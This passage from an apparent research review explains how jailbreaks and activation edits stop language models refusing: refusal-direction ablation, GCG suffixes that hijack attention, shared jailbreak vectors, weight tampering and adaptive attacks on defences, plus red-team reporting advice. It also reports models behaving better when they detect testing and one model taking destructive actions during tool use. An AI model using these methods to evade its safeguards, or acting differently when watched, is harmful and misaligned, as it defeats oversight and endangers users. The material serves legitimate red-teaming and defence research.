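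A steered activation lies somewhere between these cases. Real text produces the original activation, and steering then shifts it in a direction that text may or may not be able to reproduce. Text often can when the steering vector represents a topic or style. A judge model that read the generator's texts picked the right concept out of ten for 95.8% of 334 such vectors. This shows that the texts expressed the concepts, but not that they would change a model's replies as steering does.

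## What successful jailbreak prompts do inside the model

Akar and Cakar and colleagues chose a target inside the model and searched for text that would produce it. Other researchers have started with jailbreak prompts that already succeed and measured how they change the activations. If those prompts lower the component along the refusal direction, they do part of what ablation does, but if the component stays high, something else must stop the refusal.

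### A suffix that lowers the refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues took one adversarial suffix that works on Qwen 1.8B and tested it on 128 harmful requests that the model normally refuses. They ran each request alone, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length to control for the effect of appending any text. At the last token before the reply, they measured the cosine similarity between the activation and the refusal direction. The similarity was very high for the requests alone and stayed high with random suffixes. With the adversarial suffix, it fell to about the level measured for 128 harmless requests.

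Arditi and colleagues traced the drop in the refusal component to attention heads. Each attention layer has several heads, and each head sets its own weights for how much it takes from every earlier token. Projecting a head's output onto the refusal direction measures how much refusal component the head adds. They picked the eight heads that added the most on harmful requests and found that these heads added much less when the adversarial suffix was present. The heads normally attend to the request, but the suffix shifted their attention to its own tokens. A random suffix had a much smaller effect on their attention.

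Ablation and this suffix therefore both leave the last activation with little refusal component. Ablation deletes the component after the heads have written it, while the suffix keeps the heads from writing much of it, because the heads now take their input from the suffix instead of the harmful request. Arditi and colleagues studied a single suffix on a small model and don't claim to have explained adversarial suffixes in general.

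They also note that their result conflicts with earlier work, in which adversarial suffixes barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness. The two results may concern different directions. Zhao and colleagues examined GCG suffixes, persuasive rewording and jailbreak templates, and found that some of these methods reduce the refusal signal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

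### Drawing attention away from the request

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, studied the same effect on a much larger scale. They made 1,200 GCG suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, each optimised on one request, and added each suffix to 741 harmful requests, which gave nearly 900,000 prompts. A classifier graded the replies for harmful content. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

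They first tested which tokens must attend to the suffix for the attack to work. In 1,000 successful jailbreaks, they blocked attention from the template tokens to the suffix at every layer, and almost all the attacks failed. Blocking attention to the suffix from other tokens, such as the first words of the reply, only occasionally made an attack fail. The template block might have worked just by keeping the reply from opening agreeably, so they repeated the test with an agreeable opening already written. For most suffixes, more than 60% of the attacks still failed.

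The reverse test used 300 pairs of attacks on the same request, one failed and one successful. Ben-Tov and colleagues copied what attention had added at the template tokens in the successful run into the failed run. The change was confined to a few template tokens, but it made most of the failed attacks succeed. That differs from Akar's result on German, where recreating a suffix's effect at those tokens recovered only part of its success. The values copied in Ben-Tov's test include information from the request as well as from the suffix, so the test doesn't isolate the suffix's share.

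Ben-Tov and colleagues then measured how much of the attention output at the last template token comes from the suffix. If $y$ is everything that attention adds there in one layer, and $y_T$ is the part that comes from a group of tokens $T$, the group's dominance score is

$$D_T = \frac{y_T \cdot y}{\lVert y \rVert^2}.$$

Suppose the request contributes (1, 0) and the suffix contributes (3, 4), so the total is (4, 4). The request's score is 4/32, or 0.125, and the suffix's is 28/32, or 0.875. The scores of all the tokens add up to 1.

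GCG suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as other kinds of suffix, including random text, formatting instructions and a hand-written jailbreak that orders the model to cooperate. In one example, the request's contribution began to fade after layer 7, and the suffix dominated after layer 15. The model can still answer a request that the template tokens almost no longer attend to, probably because the reply's tokens can attend to the request directly.

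Suffixes with higher dominance scores tended to work on more requests. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation was 0.55 at layer 20, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.47 to 0.62. The relationship persisted among attacks that the model had refused, so a high score isn't merely a by-product of success. The correlation leaves most of the variation between suffixes unexplained. Ben-Tov and colleagues got better evidence of cause by intervening in the model. When they cut the strongest 1% of contributions from the user's text to the template tokens to a tenth of their size, GCG's success rate fell from 60% to between 9% and 24% on three models.

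The dominance score measures how much the suffix contributes but not what the contribution does. The suffix might crowd out the request, so that the heads have nothing harmful to respond to. That would lower the refusal component and could leave the rest of the activation much as it is for a harmless request. Or the suffix might add content that promotes compliance, which should change the activation in other directions too.

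### Three predictors of transfer

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of change while studying why a suffix optimised for one request often works on others. For Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 1B, they made 100 GCG suffixes for each of the 100 JailbreakBench requests. For Vicuna 13B and Llama-2 7B, they used one existing suffix per request. They used Llama 3 70B to judge whether each attack succeeded.

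The three predictors tested were all measured at the layer that supplied the refusal direction. Refusal connectivity is the component of the request's activation along the refusal direction when the request has no suffix. Suffix push is how much the suffix lowers that component. Orthogonal shift is how much the suffix changes the activation at right angles to the refusal direction.

If a request has the activation (2, 1) and the refusal direction is (0.6, 0.8), its refusal connectivity is 2. A suffix that moves the activation to (1.6, −1.2) lowers the component along the refusal direction from 2 to 0, which is a push of 2. It also raises the component along the orthogonal direction, (0.8, −0.6), from 1 to 2, which is an orthogonal shift of 1. Ablation would move the original activation to (0.8, −0.6), with the same push of 2 but no orthogonal shift.

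Ball and colleagues fitted a logistic regression for each model using all three predictors. Each coefficient in the table is roughly the change in the log-odds of success when that predictor rises by one standard deviation and the others stay at their averages.

| Predictor | Qwen 2.5 3B | Vicuna 13B | Llama-2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.43 | −1.37 | −0.22 | −0.30 |
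| Suffix push | 2.46 | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.88 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.17 | 0.27 | 1.20 | 0.46 |

On Llama 3.2 1B, for example, increasing push by one standard deviation multiplies the odds of success by about 2.4, and increasing orthogonal shift by one standard deviation multiplies them by about 1.6. Every coefficient except the −0.22 is statistically significant, but the tests probably overstate the certainty because the same requests and suffixes recur in thousands of pairs. Push has the largest coefficient on three of the models, but on Vicuna the coefficient for the request's own refusal connectivity is larger.

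The results for push support the view that suffixes work by lowering the component along the refusal direction, $\hat{r}$. But orthogonal shift also predicts success on all four models, and on Llama-2 it matters nearly as much as push. This is harder to explain if only the component along $\hat{r}$ matters, because a change at right angles to $\hat{r}$ should then make no difference once push and connectivity are known.

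That doesn't prove that refusal uses other directions. The regression measures the refusal component at only one layer and one token, and two suffixes that change it equally there may differ in later layers. Orthogonal shift could also be a sign of a generally powerful suffix, such as one that captures a lot of attention. On Qwen, its coefficient fell from 0.97 as the only predictor to 0.17 alongside the others, so most of its apparent effect there overlapped with theirs. Because orthogonal shift measures only the length of a change, it also doesn't show whether the change was in a second refusal direction or in the model's reading of the topic.

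Some experimental evidence suggests that orthogonal shift, the change in activations outside the refusal direction, matters in its own right. Adding a small reward for it to GCG's loss raised the number of successes on Llama 3.2 1B from 29 to 53 in 2,000 attempts. This was the best result from six settings, and larger rewards made the attack worse. Perhaps some orthogonal shift helps a suffix succeed, but too much ruins the answer. Ablation succeeds without causing such a shift where it edits the activations, so the shift isn't necessary when something other than the prompt holds the refusal component at zero.

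The three predictors also leave a lot unexplained. The regressions' pseudo-R² ranged from 0.07 on Vicuna to 0.28 on Qwen, on a scale where 0 means the regression does no better than always predicting the average rate and values approach 1 as prediction becomes perfect.

### What different kinds of jailbreak have in common

Most handwritten jailbreaks use ordinary language, unlike GCG suffixes, which are gibberish. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) compared 25 types of jailbreak, including role-play, style rules, requests split into pieces and GCG. They tested them with 352 harmful requests on four chat models (two versions of Vicuna, Qwen 1.5 14B and MPT 7B). For each effective type, they computed a jailbreak vector, which is the average difference between a middle layer's activations at the end of the user's message with the jailbreak and without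 it.

The vectors for different jailbreak types mostly had cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6. Ball and colleagues then subtracted each vector from the activations during successful jailbreaks of every type. Average success fell from 100% to between 0% and 14%, depending on the vector and the model. Subtracting a random vector of the same length left average success between 57% and 71%. The GCG vector reduced success to zero on all three models where they could build it, although most of the jailbreaks it stopped were readable text. Adding the vectors to the activations during plain harmful requests caused jailbreaks in 27% to 93% of cases, compared with at most 19% for a random vector.

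The results support Ball and colleagues' conclusion that the jailbreaks share a component, but they are weaker evidence that the jailbreaks share a whole mechanism. Suppose the first number in an activation is the refusal component, and two jailbreaks have the vectors (−1, 1, 0) and (−1, 0, 1). Their cosine similarity is 0.5, in the middle of the observed range, although they have only lowering refusal in common. Subtracting either vector adds 1 to the refusal component, so it would also block the other jailbreak. Subtracting a vector that contains the opposite of the refusal direction should therefore stop many jailbreaks, whatever else each one does.

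Ball and colleagues also tested whether jailbreaks succeed by making a request look harmless. Most types lowered the activations' similarity to a harmfulness direction, but the size of the drop didn't track how often they succeeded. A prompt that hid the request among poetry tasks caused one of the largest drops but succeeded only 33% of the time on Vicuna 13B. A prompt that cast Qwen 14B as an evil confidant caused a fairly small drop but succeeded 97% of the time. The measurement came from the token position where the refusal direction is usually found, so it may have mixed harmfulness with refusal. When they averaged over all the tokens instead, the drops were smaller on most models.

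*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the two directions separately for three attacks on Llama 3.1 8B. DAN gives the model a persona that ignores its rules, PAIR uses another language model to repeatedly reword the request, and CodeAttack hides the request in code. The table shows what successful prompts of each kind did at layer 27, before the model began its reply.

| Attack | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
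|---|---|---|
| DAN | active | suppressed |
| PAIR | suppressed | active |
| CodeAttack | suppressed | suppressed |

DAN and CodeAttack lower the refusal component, as the GCG suffixes do. With PAIR, the model answered even though the refusal direction was active. This result is the clearest evidence that a prompt can succeed without suppressing the refusal direction, and it conflicts with the claim, in a summary in the same paper, that successful attacks suppress it.

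Measuring at layer 27 weakens the evidence somewhat. In this model, the harmfulness and refusal directions are most alike around layer 12 and differ more in the late layers. Arditi and colleagues took their refusal direction for the closely related Llama-3 8B from layer 12. At that depth, a prompt that lowers activation along one direction will tend to lower it along the other, so PAIR may suppress the refusal direction earlier in the model even if it is still active at layer 27. Rewording can also change what is being requested. If PAIR's version really was milder, the model would be partly correct to represent it as less harmful.

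Chua and colleagues also measured activations during the reply. Both signals became strong again while the model was writing harmful content under DAN and PAIR, and returned more weakly under CodeAttack. They measured each attack at the token where its signals peaked, so the results don't show how long the signals lasted. The model continued with the answer anyway, so a refusal component that recovers during the reply is not always enough to stop a jailbreak. Such a recovery might still explain why some attacks fail, but this analysis left out failed attacks.

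*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs? (2024)* gives another reason to doubt that all jailbreaks work alike. It trained probes to predict from the prompt's activations whether an attack would succeed. Non-linear probes carried over to other layers better than linear ones. The paper concludes that the relevant features are spread over many directions and vary from model to model. But a probe can use information that the model doesn't, so this is weaker evidence than an intervention would give.

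### Prompts act more strongly on some tokens than on others

A prompt changes a model's activations more at some tokens than at others, according to *Steer Like the LLM*, whereas standard steering adds the same vector with the same strength at every token. The paper compared Llama 3.2 3B's activations on the same sycophantic replies with and without the instruction that produced them. At layer 16, the difference was large at some tokens and close to zero at others.

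For example, an instruction might change the activations at four tokens by 0, 3, 0.2 and 0.8 along some direction. Constant steering at the average strength would add 1 at every token, which is too much at the first and too little at the second.

The paper tested whether a simple edit with varying strength could imitate this:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,\max(0,\; w\cdot x + b)\,z.$$

The edit is rank-one, meaning that all the changes at a given layer lie along a single direction, $z$. The parameter $\alpha$ sets the overall strength, and $w$ and $b$ determine from the activation $x$ how strongly to steer at that token. Training adjusted $z$, $w$ and $b$ to bring the activations close to those the prompt produced.

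Directional ablation has nearly the same form. It adds $-\hat{r}$ scaled by $\hat{r}\cdot x$, so it also changes the activations at some tokens a lot and at others hardly at all. Subtracting a fixed refusal vector makes the same change at every token.

The imitation worked well for personality traits. The table shows how strongly replies expressed a trait on a scale of 0 to 100, averaged over evil, sycophantic and hallucinating personas. Each method edited one layer, and the replies were equally coherent across methods.

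| Edit | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant strength, difference of means | 46.1 | 49.8 | 74.8 |
| Constant strength, trained to imitate the prompt | 79.3 | 89.0 | 71.6 |
| Varying strength, trained to imitate the prompt | 91.1 | 98.8 | 83.3 |

With the same training, letting the steering strength vary added about 10 to 12 points. On the Llama models, most of the improvement over ordinary steering came from training the vector to imitate a prompt. Varying the strength gave almost no advantage when the methods edited every layer. On AxBench, which tests 500 concepts per model, editing every layer with varying strength scored 0.87 out of 2 on Gemma 2 2B and 1.12 on Gemma 2 9B, while prompting scored 0.73 and 1.08.

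Imitation worked less well for formatting instructions, such as a request for a reply in three sections. With the varying edit at all layers, models followed 49% to 71% of these instructions, depending on the model, compared with 62% to 86% with prompting. Some of the instructions contain a number, which an edit trained for one general attribute can't supply. For several types of instruction, training barely reduced the error in the activations, which suggests that the prompt's effect didn't lie along one direction. Training the edit to produce the right replies, rather than to match the prompt's activations, brought the results closer to those of prompting, at 61% to 72%.

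None of these tests involved refusal or jailbreaks, so they don't show that a jailbreak prompt varies in strength along the refusal direction. They do suggest caution about judging mechanisms by the distance between activations. *Steer Like the LLM* also compared prompts that asked for the same trait in different words. From layer 10 onwards, the varying edit, applied at all layers, matched the original prompt's activations more closely than these reworded prompts did. Single-layer edits were at first further from the original prompt's activations than no steering was, then became closer in later layers.

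### One bottleneck or several routes

Jailbreak prompts and ablation may both stop refusal by removing the component that later layers use to produce it. Evidence from GCG suffixes supports this reading. The suffixes draw attention away from the request, the heads that write the refusal direction write less of it, and suffixes that suppress the direction more strongly succeed more often. Ablation subtracts one component and leaves attention to the request in place at the point of the edit, whereas a suffix has to draw several heads' attention away from the request at once and changes much else along with it. This would help explain why lowering the refusal component is easy when editing activations but hard when limited to text.

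Alternatively, prompts and ablation may produce similar replies through different changes inside the model. The PAIR results support this most directly, and the effect of orthogonal shift is consistent with it. Mishra and colleagues tested many-example prompts but measured only total distance, so their results are weaker evidence. The shared jailbreak vectors fit either explanation, because different changes could all include a lower refusal component.

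Restoring only the refusal component would separate the two. For each type of successful jailbreak, an experimenter could reset the component along $\hat{r}$ at every layer to its value on the plain request, leave the rest of the activation unchanged, and see whether the model refuses. If refusal returned for every type, all of them would share the bottleneck. PAIR should be the exception, based on measurements by Chua and colleagues, because its refusal component is already high in the late layers and restoring it there would change little.

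## What activation attacks tell a red team about prompts

A red team attacks a model to find its failures before anyone else does. If the team ablates the refusal direction of an open-weight model and the model starts answering harmful requests, the team can fairly conclude that users will get around the safety training too, because any user can make the same edit. If people can reach the model only through a chat window, the team also needs evidence that a prompt can do what the edit did.

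Mishra and colleagues argue that researchers often assume, without testing it, that if steering a model's activations stops refusal, a prompt can too. They compare steering to a brain-computer interface, which can move a muscle without using the body's own motor control. They also claim that their theorem rules out this inference, but that goes too far, because a prompt can stop refusal without reproducing the steered activations. Still, a successful edit doesn't guarantee a working prompt, so the red team has to look for one.

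A red team can still learn from the edit. If the edited model gives detailed harmful answers, it has the knowledge, and only refusal keeps users from getting it. The team can also use the refusal direction to guide its search for a prompt, as Huang and colleagues did on Llama-3.

### Seven models under one simple attack

Mishra and colleagues used 572 harmful requests to compare steering with a simple attack that gets the reply to open with one agreeable word. The table gives the percentage of replies that contained no listed refusal phrase.

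| Model | No attack | One-word attack | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 55.9 | 99.7 | 100 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 49.8 | 99.3 | 99.0 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 47.7 | 77.4 | 100 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.1 | 96.0 | 98.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.7 | 98.1 | 100 |
| Llama-3 8B | 3.8 | 92.8 | 99.0 |
| Llama-3 8B with latent adversarial training | 0.0 | 0.0 | 91.0 |

On the first six models, the steering result correctly predicted that a simple attack would also work, at least by this metric. The last model is the exception. Its developers used latent adversarial training, which teaches a model to keep refusing while an optimiser disturbs its activations. The one-word attack never worked on this model, but steering still removed the refusal phrases from 91% of replies.

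These scores are based on phrases in the responses, and for five of the models the "success" rate was between 16% and 56% with no attack. In one published sample from Gemma 3 1B, the attacked model opened agreeably and then gave a strong warning. The metric counts that as a success whatever comes next.

The zero in the last row may also reflect the weakness of the one-word attack as much as the strength of the model. The attack failed in all 572 attempts, so its true success rate on similar requests is probably below about 0.5%, but that limit doesn't apply to role-play, rewording or an optimised suffix. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested a wider range of attacks on nine versions of Llama-3 8B, including one that the same researchers had made with latent adversarial training. They report that attackers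 could jailbreak all the safety-tuned versions. Fine-tuning and Cascade, a proprietary multi-turn prompting attack, were especially effective.

It is also unclear whether a chat user could carry out the one-word attack. Mishra and colleagues describe it once as a suffix and elsewhere as forcing the first word of the reply. A user can type a suffix, but template tokens then come between it and the reply. Forcing the first word, known as prefilling, requires an interface that lets the caller write the start of the model's answer. In *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) exclude prefilling from their definition of a prompt attack because they want to measure failures that come from the model's own behaviour. If Mishra and colleagues did prefill the word, their table compares two kinds of privileged access and contains no result for ordinary prompts.

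### Tampering as a stress test

Red teams have good reason to attack activations even when users can't. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need access to a model's internals to mount stronger attacks and diagnose failures. Che and colleagues make a related argument by comparing testing to engineering. Builders design structures for loads several times greater than they expect, and testers could likewise use attacks stronger than any they expect from users.

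"Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities" defines a model tampering attack as any attack that changes a model's weights or activations. To see what tampering reveals about prompts, the researchers trained Llama-3 8B to lose its knowledge of hazardous biology, a process known as unlearning. They used eight unlearning methods and saved the model at eight points during each, then added one model from earlier work, for a total of 65. They attacked each model with five prompt methods, including GCG and a handwritten prompt, and with six kinds of tampering. An attack succeeded if it made the model answer more multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology correctly.

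Tampering recovered far more of the unlearned knowledge than prompts did. The original model answered 70% of the questions correctly. The unlearning method that scored best overall reduced accuracy to 26%, about the same as guessing. The best prompt attack raised it to 28%, and the best tampering attack raised it to 66%. For the best model from each of the eight methods, accuracy under the strongest prompt attack was between 27% and 39%. Under the strongest tampering attack, it was between 57% and 71% for seven of them. The eighth reached only 36%, but its training had left it barely fluent.

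Fine-tuning probably didn't teach the models the answers afresh. A single training step on 64 texts about harmless biology raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. So little training on the wrong material could hardly have supplied the missing knowledge, and most of it must still have been in the weights. A red team that relied on the prompt results would have concluded that it was gone.

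### How well tampering predicts prompt attacks

Che and colleagues also asked whether a model that resists tampering resists prompts. Across the 65 models, the success rates of the prompt attacks correlated with each other at 0.78 to 0.97. Those of tampering attacks correlated more weakly and less consistently, both with each other and with those of the prompt attacks. Che and colleagues regard this as a reason to use both kinds of attack, since tampering seems to test for different weaknesses. It also means that a tampering score predicts the success of a new prompt attack less reliably than a score from another prompt attack does, at least when the new attack resembles the old ones.

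Models that were more vulnerable to optimised changes in their embeddings or activations tended to be more vulnerable to prompts as well. The same was true of pruning, which deletes the least important weights, and of fine-tuning on harmless text. Che and colleagues then used the results of some attacks to predict how badly each model would do against the most successful prompt attack. With four attacks as predictors, the reported fit rose from 0.77 to 0.83 when the four included tampering. Tampering did not consistently improve predictions for the average prompt attack, which other prompt attacks predicted best.

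The claim that tampering gives a cautious estimate is based on results from fine-tuning. The better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best of five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, then contributed a prompt attack that most of the team had not seen. Fine-tuning matched or beat that attack on 60 of the 65 models. Nearly all the models are snapshots from eight training runs, so the 65 results are not independent.

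Che and colleagues' finding about fine-tuning did not hold for changes to activations, and the changes they tested differ from ablating the refusal direction. They optimised a perturbation of limited size at layer 5 and applied it to the tokens of a fixed sentence that introduced the questions. Their fine-tuning finding therefore doesn't show that ablation or steering gives a cautious estimate of what prompts can do.

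The evidence on refusal is thinner still. Across the nine versions of Llama-3 8B, tampering scores showed no clear correlation with scores from the five prompt attacks, which is unsurprising with so few models. Fine-tuning beat the best of the five on every version except one that had been trained to comply with everything. Tampering scores did correlate well with those of Cascade, a strong prompt attack, but tampering did not generally do better than Cascade.

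### Why a tampering score is not a ceiling

Let $a(p,e)$ be the attack success rate with prompt method $p$ and internal edit $e$, where $e=0$ means no edit. If the red team tries a set $S$ of prompt methods, then

$$\max_{p\in S} a(p,0)\;\le\;\max_{p} a(p,0)\;\le\;\max_{p,\,e} a(p,e).$$

The team wants to know the middle term, which is the most that any prompt can achieve. Testing prompts gives the left-hand term, which can be far below it. The right-hand term is the most that any combination of prompt and edit can achieve. It can't be lower than the middle term, because making no edit is one of the options.

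A steering experiment measures how often one edit works on plainly worded requests, not how often the best possible edit would work. Its result can therefore be higher or lower than the success rate of the best possible prompt. Suppose the team's prompts succeed 10% of the time and ablation succeeds 40% of the time, while the best possible prompt would succeed 60% of the time. A team that reported 40% as a cautious estimate would underestimate the best prompt's success rate by 20 points.

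On Llama-2 70B with its default system prompt, a red team that tried only Arditi and colleagues' weight edit would have underestimated the threat from per-request GCG suffixes by a factor of eight.

The prompt attacks that Che and colleagues used were also fairly weak. Their GCG runs took 10 to 50 steps and tested 5,120 to 25,600 candidates, 2% to 10% of a standard run. Tampering took much less computing, with at most 16 training steps for the fine-tuning attacks in their compute comparison, which makes it an attractive stress test. But a longer prompt search might have overtaken fine-tuning on more of the models, so the figure of 64 out of 65 partly reflects how short the prompt searches were.

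### When a search finds nothing

A failed token search does not show that a model is safe. With images, researchers can at least tell when a defence has failed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, notes that despite over 9,000 papers on adversarial examples, anyone with access to an image classifier's weights can still easily fool it by following the gradient. For text, the paper repeats Nicholas Carlini's point that finding an adversarial input is itself a hard discrete search, so it is unclear how anyone would check that a model had become robust.

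*Position* (2025), which argues that research on attacking and defending language models has made no progress, correctly points out that the best attacks on these models often come from human experts, whereas the best attacks on image classifiers came from optimisers with access to the weights. The paper also describes discrete optimisation as close to random search. That is a little too harsh, since Cardoso and colleagues found that using GCG's gradient to choose swaps works better than choosing them at random.

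How much a failed search should reassure a red team depends on how often the search succeeds when a working prompt exists. Call that rate $d$, and let $\pi$ be the probability that the team gave to such a prompt existing before it searched. After a failure, the probability becomes

$$\frac{\pi(1-d)}{1-\pi d}.$$

Suppose the team starts with a 50% probability that a working prompt exists. If its search succeeds in nine out of ten cases where such a prompt exists, a failed search lowers that probability to about 9%. If the search succeeds in only one in ten, the probability falls only to 47%, so the team learns almost nothing. Carlini and colleagues measured a success rate of roughly one in ten for the better of their two searches.

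A red team rarely knows $d$ for its own search, but it can estimate it roughly by first running the search on a model with a known weakness. If the search misses the known prompts, its failure on the real target means little. Finding them is weaker evidence that the search would work on the target, because the unknown prompt may be harder to find.

### Adaptive attacks and human testers

Many published defences owe their good scores to weak attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested 12 defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. For each defence, they chose the attack they thought most likely to work and adapted it, reaching success rates above 90% against most of the 12.

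Some of the defences were meant to stop jailbreaks, and others to stop prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document or email that the model will read for a user. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore such instructions, 2% of a fixed set of attacks succeeded, compared with 96% of attacks from an adaptive search. An attacker that used reinforcement learning to improve its prompts defeated Circuit Breakers, a jailbreak defence that trains the model's activations, on every HarmBench request.

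Nasr and colleagues call current gradient-based attacks unreliable and generally recommend methods that work on the text directly. Their reinforcement-learning attack trains a language model to propose better prompts. Their search attack uses a genetic algorithm in which a language model suggests the changes. Gradient search can sometimes do almost as well. Against RPO, a defence that adds an optimised protective prompt, it succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 98% for reinforcement learning. However, a red team can't tell in advance whether its gradient search will work.

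Human testers found attacks that the automated search missed. The search succeeded on 69% of a selected group of scenarios and defences, while participants in a red-teaming competition collectively succeeded on all of them. More than 500 people took part, and at least one of them succeeded in each case, but a typical person might not have. The two efforts also didn't have equal budgets. The collective figure may still be more relevant to a developer deciding whether to release a model, because a popular model will have many more than 500 people trying to break it.

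Knowing how the defence works also helps the attacker. MELON detects prompt injection by running the model a second time on a different task, and the attacker is not supposed to know about this second run. The search succeeded 76% of the time without a description of how MELON worked and 95% of the time with a full one. A test that withholds this information from the attacker therefore partly measures how well the developer keeps the defence secret.

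A failed attack on activations is less likely than a failed prompt search to be due to a poor search, because continuous optimisation is easier than searching over tokens. If a model keeps refusing under many different edits, including fine-tuning, that is better evidence of robustness than a failed GCG run. The Llama-2 70B result shows that testing one edit isn't enough.

### Steering in Anthropic's audits

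Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also uses steering in its audits. A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so auditors suppress the internal signs of that recognition and check whether its behaviour gets worse.

Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress its awareness of being tested. The model's system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety) came out about the start of October 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Hua explains in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that the researchers took some steering directions from sparse-autoencoder features related to evaluations and others from contrasting pairs of prompts, one presenting a scenario as fiction and the other as real. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that the steered model mentioned the test much less often and in some cases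 misbehaved more. It was still at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models.

Mishra and colleagues cite this result to show the power of steering, and say that one steering vector produced misaligned behaviour 8% of the time. Their reference, though, is to the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which came out months before Sonnet 4.5. The direction of the effect agrees with the other accounts, but the 8% figure is unconfirmed until someone traces it to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*.

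These experiments depend on whether the steered model resembles the model in ordinary use, when nothing indicates a test, not on whether a user could type something that reproduces the steered activations. That resemblance is also uncertain, because steering can change more than the auditors intend.

The same uncertainty came up with Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. Steering the model to suppress its awareness of being tested modestly increased its cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts, and had limited effects on other tests. The system card, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, offers two explanations. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real use than the tests suggest. Or considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would do the same with real requests, and the steering removed a safeguard that would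 also operate in real use. Thezvi writes that it shouldn't be hard to find out which is right. One way would be to measure the same internal signs of test awareness during real attempts at misuse. If they were as strong there as in the tests, the second explanation would be more likely.

Anthropic also checked its steering results for Claude Mythos Preview against the unedited model. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of part of that model's system card, researchers investigated why the model sometimes took reckless actions while using software tools. Steering towards calm, positive emotions made it deliberate less and act more destructively. Steering towards frustration, or towards a careful and analytical persona, had the opposite effect. In transcripts without steering, they found the same pattern in the model's activations just before destructive actions, with positive emotion higher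 and rigour lower than usual.

A red team could use that method for refusal. After finding an edit that stops a model refusing, the team could check whether the refusal component is also low in conversations where users got harmful answers with text alone. If so, prompts already exploit the weakness the team found with the edit. Otherwise, those users have found another route, which the team should also study.

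### What a red-team report should state

A red team should report what access each attack needs. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who have the weights, those who see the probabilities of output tokens, and those who see only the text. The team should also report whether the attacker controls the user's message, the system prompt or the start of the reply. Anthropic scores some of these separately in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5. The model was more robust to misuse than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more susceptible to prefilled replies and harmful system prompts. Averaging all three scores could have hidden that decline.

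The search budget matters most when an attack fails, because "GCG failed" could mean 10 steps or 500, and one suffix or fifty. A useful report gives the number of steps, the number of candidates tested at each step, the number of restarts and the rule for choosing the final prompt. It also plots success against budget, since a curve that is still rising at the end shows that the team stopped too soon. Nasr and colleagues suggest a sensible minimum standard, which is that a defence is not secure if a cluster of ordinary processors can break it in a day, even though that takes a lot of computation.

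Red teams also need to name the judge behind each score, since phrase metrics and harm classifiers can disagree widely on the same replies. Optimised text can fool even a good classifier, so Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand. Xu, Hu and colleagues point out that an attack can have a high success rate in one experiment and then fail to reproduce, so repeated runs are important too. They also note that two attacks with similar success rates may exploit different weaknesses.

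Finally, prompt attacks and activation attacks need separate scores. In the comparison by Mishra and colleagues, reporting only the higher score for each model would give Llama-3 8B 99.0% and its latent-adversarially trained version 91.0%, which would make them look about equally unsafe. Averaging the scores would give 95.9% and 45.5%, but these averages don't measure the risk from either someone who downloads the weights or someone who types into a chat window. The separate scores show that the training stopped the one-word attack completely but did little against steering.

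For an open-weight model, the activation score measures a direct risk, so leaving it out is a serious omission. Che and colleagues note that Meta did not mention tampering attacks in its published accounts of red-teaming Llama 2 and Llama 3, although anyone could tamper with those models once they were released. For a closed model, the score indicates what would happen if someone stole the weights, and suggests where to look for prompts.

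An activation score should also come with a measure of the edited model's abilities, because an edit that makes a model produce nonsense removes its refusals without making it dangerous. *TamperBench* (2026), a public toolkit for tampering tests, reports both. It scores harmfulness with StrongREJECT, a standard test of harmful answers, and ability with MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult academic questions.

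## Defences that train or monitor activations

Developers can also use activations for defence, either by training a model to keep refusing while an optimiser disturbs its activations, or by leaving the model unchanged and monitoring its activations for signs of an attack. Defenders use the training method even for models behind a chat window, whose users cannot edit activations, because it takes little compute and may protect against attacks that a token search would miss.

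Adversarial training attacks a model and then trains it to respond well to the attack. This is slow with text attacks because each one needs a token search. *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) compares the computation that several methods need. Ordinary refusal training runs the model forward once per step. R2D2, which trains on GCG suffixes and updates them as it goes, needs 2,566 forward passes. Methods that perturb embeddings or activations need 11, because the optimiser can follow the gradient instead of testing tokens.

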